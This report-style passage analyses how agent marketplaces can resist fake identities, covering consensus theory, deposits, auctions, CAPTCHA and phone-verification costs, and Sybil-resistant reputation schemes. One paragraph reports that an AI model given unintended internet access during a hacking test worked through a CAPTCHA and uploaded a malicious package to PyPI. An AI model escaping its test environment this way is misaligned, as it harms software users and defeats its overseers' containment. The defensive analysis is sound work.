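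The condition that participants have equal resources overall does not hold. Against 10,000 honest participants with one device each, an attacker whose cores are seven times as fast would hold 6.5 per cent of active identities with 100 cores and 41 per cent with 1,000. If each identity required a ten-second calculation every hour, a million identities would need about 143,000 cores at the same moment. Maleki and colleagues found cores for rent at about $0.016 an hour, often with a minimum charge of one minute. At that price, a million identities would cost about $38 for a single period. Finding 143,000 available cores at once would be much harder than paying for them, but an attacker who only wants to win one vote in a small marketplace needs far fewer.

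The test could also burden honest companies. An agent that sends its questions to a hosted model does little computing of its own, so a logistics company might run 300 agents on a few cores. To keep all 300 identities active, it would have to find many more cores every hour, just as an attacker would.

The scheme also needs a log with no backdated entries. Several independent witnesses could keep it, but somebody would have to choose them. If nobody chooses witnesses, the network's members must agree on the log's contents among themselves.

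### Can strangers reach agreement?

*Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023) separates three difficulties that an open network adds to the classic problem of agreement: nobody knows in advance who will take part, participants can come and go, and each may use any number of identities. In the paper's version of the problem, every participant starts with one of two values, and all honest participants must eventually settle on the same value. If everyone starts with the same value, the honest participants must settle on it.

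They prove that this is impossible if creating identities takes no resources and any fixed share of participants, however small, may be dishonest. It remains impossible even when messages arrive promptly, everyone stays online and the set of participants is known. The proof constructs different situations that look identical. Suppose 100 agents must decide whether to keep or remove the invoice tool, and all start with "keep". One is dishonest and pretends to be 99 honest agents that started with "remove". Everyone sees 198 identities, evenly split, and the 99 real honest agents must settle on "keep".

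Now suppose that only one honest agent, Ada, starts with "keep", while the other 98 start with "remove". The liar invents 98 agents for "keep" and one for "remove". Ada sees the same messages as before and settles on "keep", so the other 98 must do so too. Finally, suppose that Ada is a second liar who started with "remove" like everyone else but behaves as if she had started with "keep". The 98 honest agents must settle on "remove", but they see the same messages that made them settle on "keep", so no rule can give the right answer every time.

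The argument no longer holds if each participant can have only one identity, or if a scarce resource such as computing power or locked-up money limits what a participant can do. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden distinguish four grades of openness. The last two columns show how much of the resource attackers can hold before agreement becomes impossible.

| Grade | What the protocol knows about participants | Example | If message delays have a known limit | If delays may exceed the limit for an unknown time |
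|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully permissionless | Nothing | Bitcoin | Under 1/2, with a small chance of error | Impossible |
| Dynamically available | A changing list, with some members offline | Ouroboros | Under 1/2, with a small chance of error | Impossible |
| Quasi-permissionless | A changing list, with all honest members online | Algorand | Under 1/2 | Under 1/3 |
| Permissioned | A fixed list | Tendermint | Under 1/2 | Under 1/3 |

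In one sense, fully permissionless protocols such as Bitcoin cannot avoid a small chance of error. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that any such protocol that makes no random choices can run forever without reaching a decision, even if attackers hold a tiny share of the resource and only delay messages or crash. New participants can arrive at every step, and delaying one message at a time is enough to keep both outcomes possible. With a list of members, a protocol without random choices can withstand these delays and crashes as long as attackers hold less than half.

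A protocol can also let chance affect only how long a decision takes. *Fast Deterministically Safe Proof-of-Work Consensus* (Farahbakhsh, Losa and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully permissionless protocol whose honest members never confirm conflicting records, although the time to a decision is constant only on average. The protocol must filter out "time-travel" attacks, in which attackers save up old computing work and pass it off as new. It assumes that messages arrive promptly and that attackers hold less than a third of the computing power. A newcomer must also solve a problem that takes exponential time before it can join.

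The impossible entries in the table would remain even if no agent lied or used a fake identity. Suppose that half the agents on a list start with "keep" and half with "remove", and that a network failure separates the two halves. Neither half can tell whether the other is cut off or switched off. If the other half were switched off, it would have to decide alone, so one half settles on "keep" and the other on "remove". Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's proof needs no dishonest participants. According to *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024), an impossibility result for the dynamically available grade also holds for the fully permissionless one. This is awkward for agents because many start up for one job and then stop.

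Agreement becomes much easier if every honest member of the list stays online. *From Permissioned to Proof-of-Stake Consensus* (Komatovic, Lewis-Pye and colleagues) gives a general method for converting any protocol with a fixed list into one whose members qualify by locking up money. But an attacker can still buy old keys from former members who have withdrawn their money, and use those keys to write a false history. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that such protocols cannot prevent this without some time-dependent tool, such as keys that expire or a verifiable delay function.

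A marketplace can leave the work of agreeing on its records to a smaller group of computers that stay online, as ERC-8004 does by storing its records on existing blockchains. The computers that run Ethereum have to agree on which wallet posted each review, but not on who owns the wallets, so the blockchain works just as well if one person owns them all.

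## What does it achieve to make identities cost something?

Bitcoin gives participants influence in proportion to their computing power and does not count how many people take part. An operator who splits one machine's work among a hundred names therefore gains nothing.

Splitting a stake across several identities is pointless only if influence is strictly proportional to stake. Any rule that gives small holders more influence per dollar also rewards a large holder for posing as many small ones. Suppose a marketplace tried to limit the influence of the rich by giving each identity votes equal to the square root of its stake. A hundred dollars under one name would carry 10 votes, but the same money split evenly among a hundred names would carry 100.

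| What the network requires | What it limits | What it leaves open | What an honest member loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Influence per unit of computing power | A party that owns or rents most of the machines | Electricity and hardware |
| Stake | Influence per dollar locked up | A rich party, or a manager who votes with other people's money | Interest while the money is locked up |
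| Registration fee | Names per dollar spent | Repeated use of a name after one payment | The whole fee |
| Refundable deposit | Names held at one time per dollar | Fraud that nobody detects, or that earns more than the deposits | Interest, and the deposit itself after a wrong verdict |

Control of a network can be more concentrated than ownership of its resources. In delegated proof of stake, coin holders let a few delegates run the network. *Toward Web 4.0* mentions known takeover risks in networks of this kind, such as Steem and TRON.

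### When does an attack still pay?

An attack that needs *k* identities at a cost of *c* each is profitable when the gain *G* exceeds *kc*. In the vote on the poisoned invoice tool, 11 false identities were enough to overturn a majority of 55 to 45. If the marketplace holds a $50 deposit per identity for a year and confiscates it for cheating, the attacker puts $550 at risk. An attacker who hopes to skim $200 from careless buyers would lose money, but one who diverts a single invoice payment of $20,000 would clear $19,450 even after losing every deposit.

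An honest newcomer gets the $50 back and loses only a year's interest, which is $2.50 at 5 per cent. That is still more than the $0.70 the median paid agent on Base had received by May 2026. To deter the invoice fraud, the deposit would have to be over $1,818. The newcomer would then lose $91 a year in interest, and the logistics company with 300 agents would have to lock up about $545,000.

These calculations assume that the marketplace always catches the fraud. If it confiscates deposits with probability *q*, the attack pays when *G* > *kqc*, so a marketplace that catches only half of all frauds must double the deposit to deter the same attack. Some networks pair deposits with spot checks for this reason. The attacker also gains by reusing identities. If the same 11 identities win ten votes before anyone notices, each vote costs a tenth as much.

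### The burden on newcomers when names are free

Friedman and Resnick used a simple game to prove that free names harm honest members in another way. In each round, members pair off at random and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim loses 1. After each round, a fraction *α* of the members leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up a name's history, but anyone can take a new name for free.

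If names were permanent, members could punish a cheat in the next round and keep cooperating with everyone else. When names are free, the cheat can come back as a newcomer. Members could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence by anybody. In theory this keeps everyone honest, but one vandal or one mistake would end all cooperation.

A sturdier rule is "paying your dues", in which established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it. A fresh start must cost a cheat at least the 1 point that cheating gains. Let *q* now be the probability that a veteran demands dues on meeting a newcomer. A newcomer meets a veteran with probability 1 − *α* and is 2 points worse off if it pays, so its first round costs it 2(1 − *α*)*q* on average. Veterans gain an extra point each time they collect, which is worth *αq* per round. The gap between the two positions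 is (2 − *α*)*q*, and a cheat remains in the game to suffer it with probability 1 − *α*. Leaving mistakes aside, dues therefore deter cheating if

(1 − *α*)(2 − *α*)*q* ≥ 1.

If a tenth of the members leave each round (*α* = 0.1), veterans must demand dues about 58 per cent of the time. Each time a veteran collects dues, the newcomer loses 2 points and the veteran gains 1, so the group loses a point. Averaged over all members and rounds, the loss is *α*/(2 − *α*) of what full cooperation would bring, or about 5 per cent. If a quarter leave each round, the loss is 14 per cent.

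Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large network where people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does noticeably better than a transfer from newcomers to veterans, provided that *α* is below 0.3. Veterans must be better off than newcomers, or people would gain by cheating and starting again under a new identity. A returning cheat looks exactly like a genuine newcomer, so any penalty must fall on both. The transfer creates the necessary gap between newcomers and veterans with the least waste. Requiring it only after a round in which somebody cheated would make little difference in a large network, though it might seem fairer, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round. Restricting newcomers to low-stakes deals until they have built up a record wastes more than the transfer does.

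Agents could make the burden heavier, because *α* is very high if each one starts under its own name, does a single job and then stops. A principal could avoid paying dues repeatedly by using one name for successive agents, but buyers would then see one rating for several different programs.

An entry fee can replace dues, and if the network shares out the proceeds, members get their money back on average. But a fee works poorly when some members are much richer than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a tenth of the members leave each round and the rich mind losing a dollar only a hundredth as much as the poor. A fee high enough to deter the rich from cheating is equivalent to a loss of about 111 points for a poor member, who can expect to gain only 10 points from joining. Friedman and Resnick's solution is a name that each person can obtain only once, which requires an intermediary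 that can recognise people.

### An auction in which a second name pays

Some rules make extra names worthless even if they are free. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call an auction false-name-proof if a bidder can never do better than to bid honestly under one name. In the well-known Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, each winner pays the value that its presence takes away from the other bidders. They show that this auction is not false-name-proof, although honest bidding is always best if everyone has just one name.

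Suppose a data centre auctions two time slots. Agent A would pay $7 for either slot and $14 for both. Agent B needs both slots and would pay $12. A wins both slots and pays $12, the value B would have got from them.

Now A enters under two names, A1 and A2, and bids $7 for one slot under each. Both win. Without A1, the best choice would be to give both slots to B, for a value of $12. With A1 in the auction, the other bidders get only the $7 that A2's slot is worth, so A1 pays the difference of $5. A2 also pays $5, so A gets both slots for $10 instead of the $12 they would have cost under one name.

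No redesign can fix this and still guarantee that the slots go to whoever values them most. Suppose two separate bidders compete with B, each wanting one slot and valuing it at $7. Either would still win with any value above $5, so an auction that rewards honest bidding cannot charge them more than $5 each. A single bidder who offers $7 for each slot then can't be charged more than $10 for the pair, or it would pose as two bidders. But then a bidder who values the slots at only $5.50 each gains by claiming $7 for each, because it gets both for at most $10 and shuts out B, who values them more. Yokoo and colleagues prove the general case in this way.

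The trouble arises because B has no use for a single slot. If every bidder values each additional slot no more than the one before, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction is safe from false names. An agent buying interchangeable hours of computing time would usually meet that condition, but one assembling a set of tools that only work together would not. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presents a protocol that withstands false names even when the condition fails. In simulations, it created more value than always selling everything as one lot, but it doesn't guarantee the best allocation.

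### When can a network confiscate an attacker's stake?

Locking up money costs an attacker little if the network always returns it. Suppose the participants in a blockchain have staked $1 billion, which could earn 4 per cent a year elsewhere. An attacker who matches their stake for a day gives up about $110,000 in interest and, if the coin keeps its price, recovers the full $1 billion. Economists call this a flow cost, since it depends on how long the attack lasts. If the network confiscated the stake, the attacker would bear a stock cost, which depends on the stake's value.

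*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, by Eric Budish, Andrew Lewis-Pye and Tim Roughgarden, works out when confiscation can succeed. An attack here means getting honest participants to confirm conflicting records, for example to spend the same coin twice. The paper requires that every such attack cost the attacker money without harming honest participants, so a crash in the coin's price, which hurts everybody, doesn't count.

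No protocol can meet this requirement if honest members may be offline and the attacker holds at least half of the resources. Suppose the attacker's half stops talking to the honest half, builds a conflicting record and publishes it later. A member who was offline sees two records with equal backing, and each side behaves as if it had never heard from the other. The member can't tell which side is honest, so a rule that confiscated the attacker's stake would confiscate the honest half's stake if the roles were reversed.

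If messages can be delayed for an unknown time, an attacker with a third of the stake can exploit a loss of contact between two groups of honest members that hold a third each. It can get each group to confirm a different record, even if every honest member is online. The attacker may have sold its stake by the time the groups compare their records.

Confiscation does work if honest members stay online, can always reach one another within some known time limit, and face an attacker with less than two-thirds of the stake. This limit can be days or weeks, long enough for people to resolve problems outside the network. Budish and his co-authors describe a protocol with three stages of voting, in which anyone who signs conflicting votes produces evidence of their guilt. The third stage ensures that honest members see this evidence before the attacker can withdraw their stake. The honest members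 then agree on a new starting point without the guilty party's stake. This result helps justify Ethereum's long waiting period for withdrawing stake.

This would be hard to copy in a marketplace. Anyone can see guilt in two conflicting signatures, but a false review or a poisoned tool seldom leaves such clear evidence. Somebody has to judge the case, and a bad judge can take an honest seller's deposit. Plain entry fees need no such authority, which Friedman and Resnick count as an advantage.

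### Have agents made fake accounts cheaper?

Ordinary websites make identities costly by requiring CAPTCHAs and text-message codes and by treating new accounts with suspicion. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 points to a fall in price only for CAPTCHAs, which were already cheap to pass.

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for programs. Services that employ people to solve them charge roughly 0.5 to 2 cents each, according to earlier measurements cited in *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Commercial AI models were at first more expensive than people. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) lists two at 2.4 cents and 3 to 13 cents per puzzle. *COGNITION* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 could solve the easier types for under 10 cents, but that six harder types, such as adding up dice or clicking icons in order, cost ten to a hundred times as much.

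Newer solvers run on the attacker's own computer, with no charge per puzzle. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, passed 92.6 per cent of 500 live sessions of Google's reCAPTCHA using free models on an ordinary laptop. This saves an attacker a cent or two per account compared with hiring people to solve the puzzles, though the convenience may matter more.

General-purpose agents are less dependable than these specialised solvers. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), people solved 93.3 per cent of the puzzles and every agent fell far short. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90 per cent of a different set. When they also checked whether the clicks and drags leading to an answer made sense, its score fell to 24 per cent, and no agent exceeded 45 per cent.

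Even a stronger model can get stuck on a CAPTCHA. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had unintended internet access during a hacking test, tried to open an account on PyPI, a public library of Python software. *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026) reports that hundreds of pages of the model's 1,022-page transcript dealt with the CAPTCHA. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) relays an account of the model puzzling over which shape was the odd one out until the challenge expired. The model eventually uploaded a malicious package, so the CAPTCHA only delayed the attack. A marketplace for agents would gain little from CAPTCHAs anyway, since they would also keep out honest agents whose principals weren't there to help.

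Phone checks usually cost more. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) tracks the price of text-message verifications in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025 of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. Verifications are expensive in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and the rules require photo ID. Phone checks for the 11 false voters would therefore cost about $54 with Japanese numbers and $1.10 with British ones, and many platforms let the attacker choose which country's numbers to use. Vendors also vary in quality. Verifications for American Facebook accounts worked 21 per cent of the time with one large vendor and over 90 per cent with another.

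These figures don't show that agents have made phone checks cheaper to pass. The price depends largely on SIM cards and the equipment to run them, and a better language model doesn't change what those cost. AI does make an account more useful once it is open, because a bot can adapt its messages to the people it is addressing. In the break-even condition, this raises the gain without changing the cost.

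There is even less evidence about account age. Sivakorn and Gottlieb report that reCAPTCHA considers the age of a user's Google account and may let a trusted user through without a puzzle. The Cambridge researchers found small vendors that resell existing accounts or "farm" new ones, but their index tracks the price of verification codes, not of aged accounts. AI models can't shorten the wait, but an attacker can open a thousand accounts today and let them all age together. An age requirement is a better defence against whitewashing, since an attacker who ruins the reputation of a year-old account needs another that is already a year old.

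## Can a reputation score survive fake reviewers?

A deposit or an entry fee makes fake reviewers more expensive. A marketplace can also try to make them less useful by giving more weight to ratings from agents who are themselves well rated, so praise from a new account counts for little. But the reviewers' own reputations also come from ratings, which an attacker can fake too.

### Averaging opinions until they settle

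EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, handles this circularity by repeated averaging. Each peer turns its record of good and bad dealings into shares of trust that add up to 1. Let *c*<sub>ij</sub> be the share that peer *i* gives to peer *j*. In each round, every peer passes on its current score in these proportions, so *j*'s new score is

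*t*<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> *c*<sub>ij</sub> *t*<sub>i</sub>.

The rounds continue until the scores stop changing. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, works in much the same way but uses links instead of ratings.

Suppose peers A and B are honest and M is malicious. A has had good dealings with both B and M, so it splits its trust equally between them. B gives all its trust to A. M invents a fake peer, S, and M and S give all their trust to each other. In every round, half of A's score goes to M and then stays with M and S. The honest peers' combined score halves every two rounds, so after 20 rounds they hold less than a thousandth of the total.

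To prevent this, EigenTrust has a set of pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders. A fraction *a* of all trust returns to them in each round:

*t*<sub>j</sub> = (1 − *a*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *c*<sub>ij</sub> *t*<sub>i</sub> + *a* *p*<sub>j</sub>,

where *p*<sub>j</sub> is *j*'s share of the returned trust. If A is the only pre-trusted peer and *a* is 0.2, the scores settle as follows.

| | A | B | M | S |
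|---|---|---|---|---|
| M gives its trust to A, as B does | 56% | 22% | 22% | – |
| M and S give their trust to each other | 29% | 12% | 33% | 26% |

One fake peer has moved M ahead of A, the pre-trusted peer. Pre-trust still limits the damage. A fifth of the ring's trust leaves in each round, so the ring's total can't exceed five times what A passes to it per round, however many fakes M adds. Raising *a* to 0.5 would cut the ring's share from 59 per cent to 29 per cent, but the scores would then reflect little beyond A's own opinions.

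Somebody also has to choose the pre-trusted peers, so Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, don't regard EigenTrust as fully distributed. Returning the trust to all peers equally would avoid this choice, but an attacker with 900 of 1,000 identities would then receive 90 per cent of that trust.

### Copying the whole network

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function can get round this problem, apart from trivial ones that give everybody the same score. A symmetric function ignores who is who, so renaming the peers just moves the scores to the new names.

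To prove this, suppose an honest peer, X, scores higher than the attacker, M. M creates a fake copy of every peer and reproduces every rating among the copies. The network now has two identical halves with no links between them, and M controls the copy of X in the fake half. Swapping the halves leaves the network's structure unchanged, so a symmetric function must give X and its copy the same score. Through the copy, M now ties with a peer that used to outrank it. On a public blockchain, M can download the ratings it needs to copy.

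Copying a large network would take many identities, but the attacker doesn't need that many. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function can protect its rankings even against an attacker limited to one extra identity.

EigenTrust with pre-trusted peers isn't symmetric, because swapping A with another peer would change the scores. So the theorem doesn't apply to it, yet M still gained from a single fake. Treating some peers differently is necessary but not sufficient for Sybil-proofness.

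### Scores from one buyer's viewpoint

Cheng and Friedman also found that each buyer can avoid this problem by computing its own scores, following links of trust outwards from itself. A copied network then has no effect on the buyer's scores unless the buyer has a link into it, and every path to a fake must pass through an identity that somebody honest chose to trust.

They considered scores that give each path a value and combine the values of separate paths. Such a score is Sybil-proof if it meets three conditions. Making a path longer must never raise its value, or an attacker could gain by adding fakes to the end. Adding a path must never lower a score. And splitting a path into two narrower ones must not raise their combined value, or an attacker could gain by dividing its incoming trust among several names.

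Maximum flow meets these conditions. It treats each link as a pipe whose width is the amount of trust, and scores a seller by how much could flow to it from the buyer. Suppose a buyer trusts M by 3 and an honest seller, N, by 1, and M trusts N by 3. N scores 4, of which 3 comes through M, and M scores 3. If M invents a seller, S, and declares a trust of 1,000 in it, S still scores only 3, because no more than that can reach M.

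But M can still overtake N without raising its own score, by withdrawing its rating of N, which lowers N's score from 4 to 1. Loiseau therefore lists maximum flow as protecting the value of scores but not their ranking. Stannat and colleagues credit it with protecting both, but in their model an attacker only adds links. PathRank protects both value and ranking. It ranks sellers by the shortest path from the buyer, counting strong trust as a short distance. M can interfere only with paths that run through M, and any seller further along such a path already ranks below M.

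These guarantees apply to each identity separately, so M can create a hundred fakes with a score of 3 each. That hardly matters to a buyer who wants the single best seller, but it is a serious problem if every identity with a good score is entitled to something.

### When agents can spend their scores

Some networks let members do work for one another without money, and give priority to those who have contributed most. *Accounting Mechanisms for Distributed Work Systems* (Seuken, Tang and Parkes, 2010) describes scoring in these networks as accounting. A reputation system roughly averages opinions about a member, while an accounting system subtracts the work a member has received from the work that member has done.

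The simplest attack is to lie about work done. In one example, an agent raises its score from 0 to 30 in BarterCast, an accounting system for file sharing, by falsely reporting that it did 10 units of work for each of three others. A proposed remedy, Drop-Edge, ignores reports from any agent currently competing for the work in question.

Fake agents get past this rule. Suppose M does 10 units of real work for a buyer, then reports that three fake agents each did 10 units for M. M isn't competing, so its reports count. Each fake can now collect work from the buyer, and M can invent more when their credit runs out.

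Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, proved that every accounting system has this weakness if it meets four conditions:

- Agents that have neither done nor received any work have no effect on other agents' scores.
- Scores don't depend on agents' names.
- False reports never help the agent that makes them, even in the long run.
- An agent that has earned enough trust can pass it on to any number of others.

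By the last condition, M could introduce a hundred real workers to the buyer, and each would receive some work in return. Names don't matter, so a hundred fakes with the same reports must receive just as much work. M does a fixed amount of honest work but can create any number of fakes, so the free work it gets per unit of honest work has no upper limit.

Seuken and Parkes claimed more than they proved in an earlier paper, *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* (2011). They assumed only that a single report could raise a stranger's score, and treated the attack as requiring no work. Stannat and colleagues pointed out that M first has to do real work for the buyer, so one fake yields only a limited return. Seuken and Parkes agreed. The gain is still unlimited if new recommendations don't reduce the value of earlier ones, as in BarterCast. The 2014 proof accounts for M's initial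 work.

A weaker guarantee is still possible if an agent only needs to be able to pass its trust on to one other agent. The 2014 paper describes a system that keeps a balance for each agent that makes recommendations. Whenever the buyer works for somebody M recommended, M's balance falls, and once it runs out, the buyer ignores M's recommendations. M can still use a fake to get some work for free, but only a limited amount.

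Removing even this gain requires giving something else up. The buyer could deduct the work from M's own score as well as from the balance. A fake would then bring M nothing, but M would also lose score for recommending a real worker, and would do better to withhold the recommendation. Seuken and Parkes prove that, given the first two conditions, no system can combine truthful reporting, even this limited passing-on of trust, and complete protection from fakes. Any two of the three are possible. For instance, a system that gives everyone a score of zero is truthful and immune to fakes, but useless.

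The 2011 paper offers a different compromise, which assumes that an attacker has at most *K* fakes. The buyer recomputes a seller's score with every possible group of up to *K* agents left out, and uses the lowest result. With 1,000 agents and *K* = 2, doing this directly takes 500,501 calculations. A seller also needs favourable reports from more than *K* others before it gets any credit, and if agents meet at random, the chance of that falls exponentially as *K* rises. Seuken and Parkes had in mind people with one internet address at home and another at work. If an operator can create a thousand keys in a second, *K* would have to be so high that honest agents would have no score either.

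### Putting a limit on the gain

In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture that no reputation system can rate every kind of contribution, do without trusted parties and resist Sybil attacks all at once. A trusted service can rate anything and check who its members are, but everyone has to trust it. Cryptographic proofs of storage or bandwidth remove the need for a trusted service, but no such proof exists for a helpful forum post. Members can rate any contribution without a trusted service, but fake members can submit ratings too. The argument rests on examples, and the three properties are probably too loosely defined for anyone to prove or refute the conjecture as it stands.

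MeritRank computes scores from members' ratings and allows fakes to bring some gain. Its random walks start from an observer and move at each step to someone the current member has rated, following higher ratings more often. A member scores well if many walks reach it. Because a member's outgoing ratings count only in proportion to one another, a hundred fakes recommended by the same member share what a single fake would have received.

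M could still arrange its fakes in a long chain, so MeritRank ends the walk at each step with probability *α*. A walk that has reached M then takes at most (1 − *α*)/*α* further steps on average. For *α* = 0.4 this is 1.5, so all the fakes together can get at most 1.5 times the score that M earned from honest members, however many fakes there are. The returned trust in EigenTrust limits a ring in the same way.

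A second rule multiplies a member's score by 1 − *β* if nearly all the walks that reach it pass through one other member. This is normally true of M's fakes, so setting *β* = 0.5 halves their scores, but it also halves the score of an honest newcomer with a single customer.

Nasrulin and colleagues simulated attacks on the forum of MakerDAO, a cryptocurrency project, using nearly three years of activity with 2,057 participants and 35,853 links between them. They picked the attacker at random from the ten members with the highest reputation. Both rules limited the attacker's gain as the number of fakes grew, and the *β* rule distorted the other scores less. Letting old ratings fade increased the attacker's gain, because it gives recent ratings more weight and an attacker can supply new fakes every week.

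The simulated walks started from the ten most reputable members, which the system chose again each week. An attacker already in that group is therefore a harsh test. But anyone who gets into the top ten also helps decide who else is trusted. A buyer could avoid this by starting the walks from sellers it has dealt with itself.

*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) describes a protocol that lets honest users deal with one another reliably and limits the damage each malicious user can do, rather than limiting scores. Because the limit applies to each user, it is most useful where creating a new identity takes money or effort.

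### A good record in the wrong skill

A score can mislead a buyer even if every rating is honest, since an agent that is good at one job may be bad at another. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) tests whether agents should have a separate score for each skill. It uses published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, such as those for payments, music and notes. The results cover 14 agents with 168 tasks each, or 2,352 attempts, all marked by a program.

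Sending every task to the agent with the best overall record gave an average score of 0.743 out of 1. Choosing the best agent for each app raised this to 0.784. On a harder set of tasks, the gain was only 0.01. Xia and Wang attribute these small gains to the agents being similar to one another and thoroughly tested. They expect separate scores to matter more in a marketplace of specialists with short records.

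Short records create a problem of their own, because an agent may have tried a particular skill only once or twice. Xia and Wang therefore borrow evidence from related skills. With one related skill, the estimate is

(*no* + *βn*′*o*′) / (*n* + *βn*′),

where *n* is the number of attempts at the skill the buyer needs, *o* is their average score, and *n*′ and *o*′ are the same figures for the related skill. The factor *β* (unconnected with MeritRank's) sets how much related evidence counts, and Xia and Wang use 0.1. An agent that averaged 0.5 on two phone tasks and 0.9 on 20 note-taking tasks would get an estimate of 0.7 for phone tasks. In simulations with one attempt per skill, borrowing reduced the average shortfall from the best possible choice from 0.176 to 0.107.

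If an agent has never tried a phone task, *n* = 0 and the estimate becomes *βn*′*o*′ / *βn*′, which is *o*′. One perfect note-taking task therefore gives the agent a perfect estimate for phone tasks. When Xia and Wang added such an agent to the AppWorld pool, it received the phone tasks though it couldn't do them, and the shortfall rose from 0 to 0.94.

The attacker doesn't have to lie, so checking the evidence more carefully wouldn't expose it. Limiting the number of note-taking records or lowering *β* wouldn't help either, because both quantities cancel out of the formula. Xia and Wang also tried borrowing only between skills that tend to go together. This failed because note-taking and phone skills do go together among honest agents, with a correlation of 0.86.

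A rule against borrowing for any agent with no direct attempts at the skill did work, bringing the shortfall back to 0. But an attacker can satisfy the rule by failing one phone task on purpose. It then needs many more note-taking successes to make up for the failure. In the test, 64 were enough, and the formula puts the resulting estimate at 6.4/7.4, or about 0.86. After two failures, 64 successes were not enough. By the formula, though, 128 would bring the estimate back to 0.86, so the number of successes needed rises only in proportion to the number of failures.

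A marketplace could require ten direct attempts before it borrows anything, which would raise the number of successes an attacker needs to about 640. Whether that deters anyone depends on how much an easy task costs to run, and honest newcomers would have to wait longer for a useful score. The method also relies on a program to mark each attempt, but translations and summaries usually need somebody's opinion, which fake reviewers can supply.

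### What can a buyer infer from a stranger's score?

A high public score is good evidence only if honest sellers are more likely to have one than frauds are. Suppose that one seller in ten is a fraud and that 60 per cent of honest sellers score above 90. If forging a score costs a fraction of a cent, as it did on two of the three ERC-8004 blockchains, every fraud might have one. Among sellers above 90, the share of frauds is then

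0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 16 per cent.

A buyer that insists on a high score would be worse off than one that picked at random. If forging a high score were expensive enough that only three in ten frauds did it, the share of frauds among high scorers would fall to about 5 per cent. A high score can therefore be evidence of fraud or of honesty, depending on what it costs to fake in that marketplace. A low score is ambiguous too, because a competitor may have paid for the bad reviews.

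A buyer with some history of its own can do better by ignoring the public average and computing a score from the sellers it already trusts. Often no path of trust will lead from them to an unfamiliar seller, so the buyer will have learned nothing about that seller and should risk only what it can afford to lose. If there is a path, the buyer should check what the seller did to earn the trust. Xia and Wang's attacker used easy tasks to win hard ones, and a seller could likewise use cheap jobs to win expensive ones. Reading a hundred invoices correctly for five cents each is weak evidence that a seller can be trusted with a $20,000 payment.

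## How far can links of trust limit the damage from fake identities?

Maximum flow keeps a fake from scoring higher than the trust its creator has earned, but a hundred fakes can each have that score, and a buyer could lose money to all of them. A network can limit the total loss by making each purchase use up some of the trust it relies on. If the buyer trusts M by 3, M's hundred fakes can then take only 3 between them.

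### The attacker's bottleneck

An attack edge is a link of trust from an honest participant to an identity the attacker controls. The attacker can create identities and link them to one another without limit, but only an honest participant can grant an attack edge.

Suppose honest agents have granted two attack edges, each with a capacity of 10. Draw a line around everything the attacker controls. Only those two links lead in from outside, so at most 20 can cross the line. It makes no difference whether four Sybils lie behind it or 10,000, or whether they declare a trust of 1,000 in one another. The links that cross such a line are called a cut. If *H* is the set of honest participants, *A* the set of identities the attacker controls and *c*(*u*, *v*) the capacity of the link from *u* to *v*, the limit is

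*C*(*H*, *A*) = Σ *c*(*u*, *v*), summed over all links from *H* to *A*.

The same rule applies to every link, so the limit holds even if nobody knows which identities are the attacker's.

### Admitting strangers by random walks

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) used attack edges to decide which strangers a member of a peer-to-peer network should agree to work with. It relied on a network of friendships between people. An attacker with many fakes and few honest friends gives that network an unusual structure, in which removing a few links would cut off many identities.

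Searching a large network for the worst such bottleneck takes too much computing, so SybilGuard uses random walks that pass from friend to friend. Each member randomly chooses in advance which link a walk will leave by, depending on the link it arrives by. Two walks that cross the same link in the same direction therefore stay together from then on. A member accepts a stranger if their walks meet.

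Honest walks usually meet if they are long enough. Two random samples of 2,000 members from a network of a million share at least one member about 98 per cent of the time. Walks from Sybils can enter the honest part of the network only through an attack edge, and those that enter through the same edge merge into one path. SybilGuard accepts at most one identity for each step of the walk, so each attack edge admits no more Sybils than a walk has steps. In a simulated network of a million members, walks needed about 2,000 steps. With walks of that length, 500 attack edges could admit as many Sybils as there were honest members.

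Longer walks are also more likely to enter the attacker's part of the network. If there are *g* attack edges and *n* honest members, a walk of *l* steps from a random honest member crosses an attack edge with probability at most *gl*/*n*. With 100 attack edges and a million honest members, this bound is 20 per cent for a walk of 2,000 steps and 0.1 per cent for a walk of ten.

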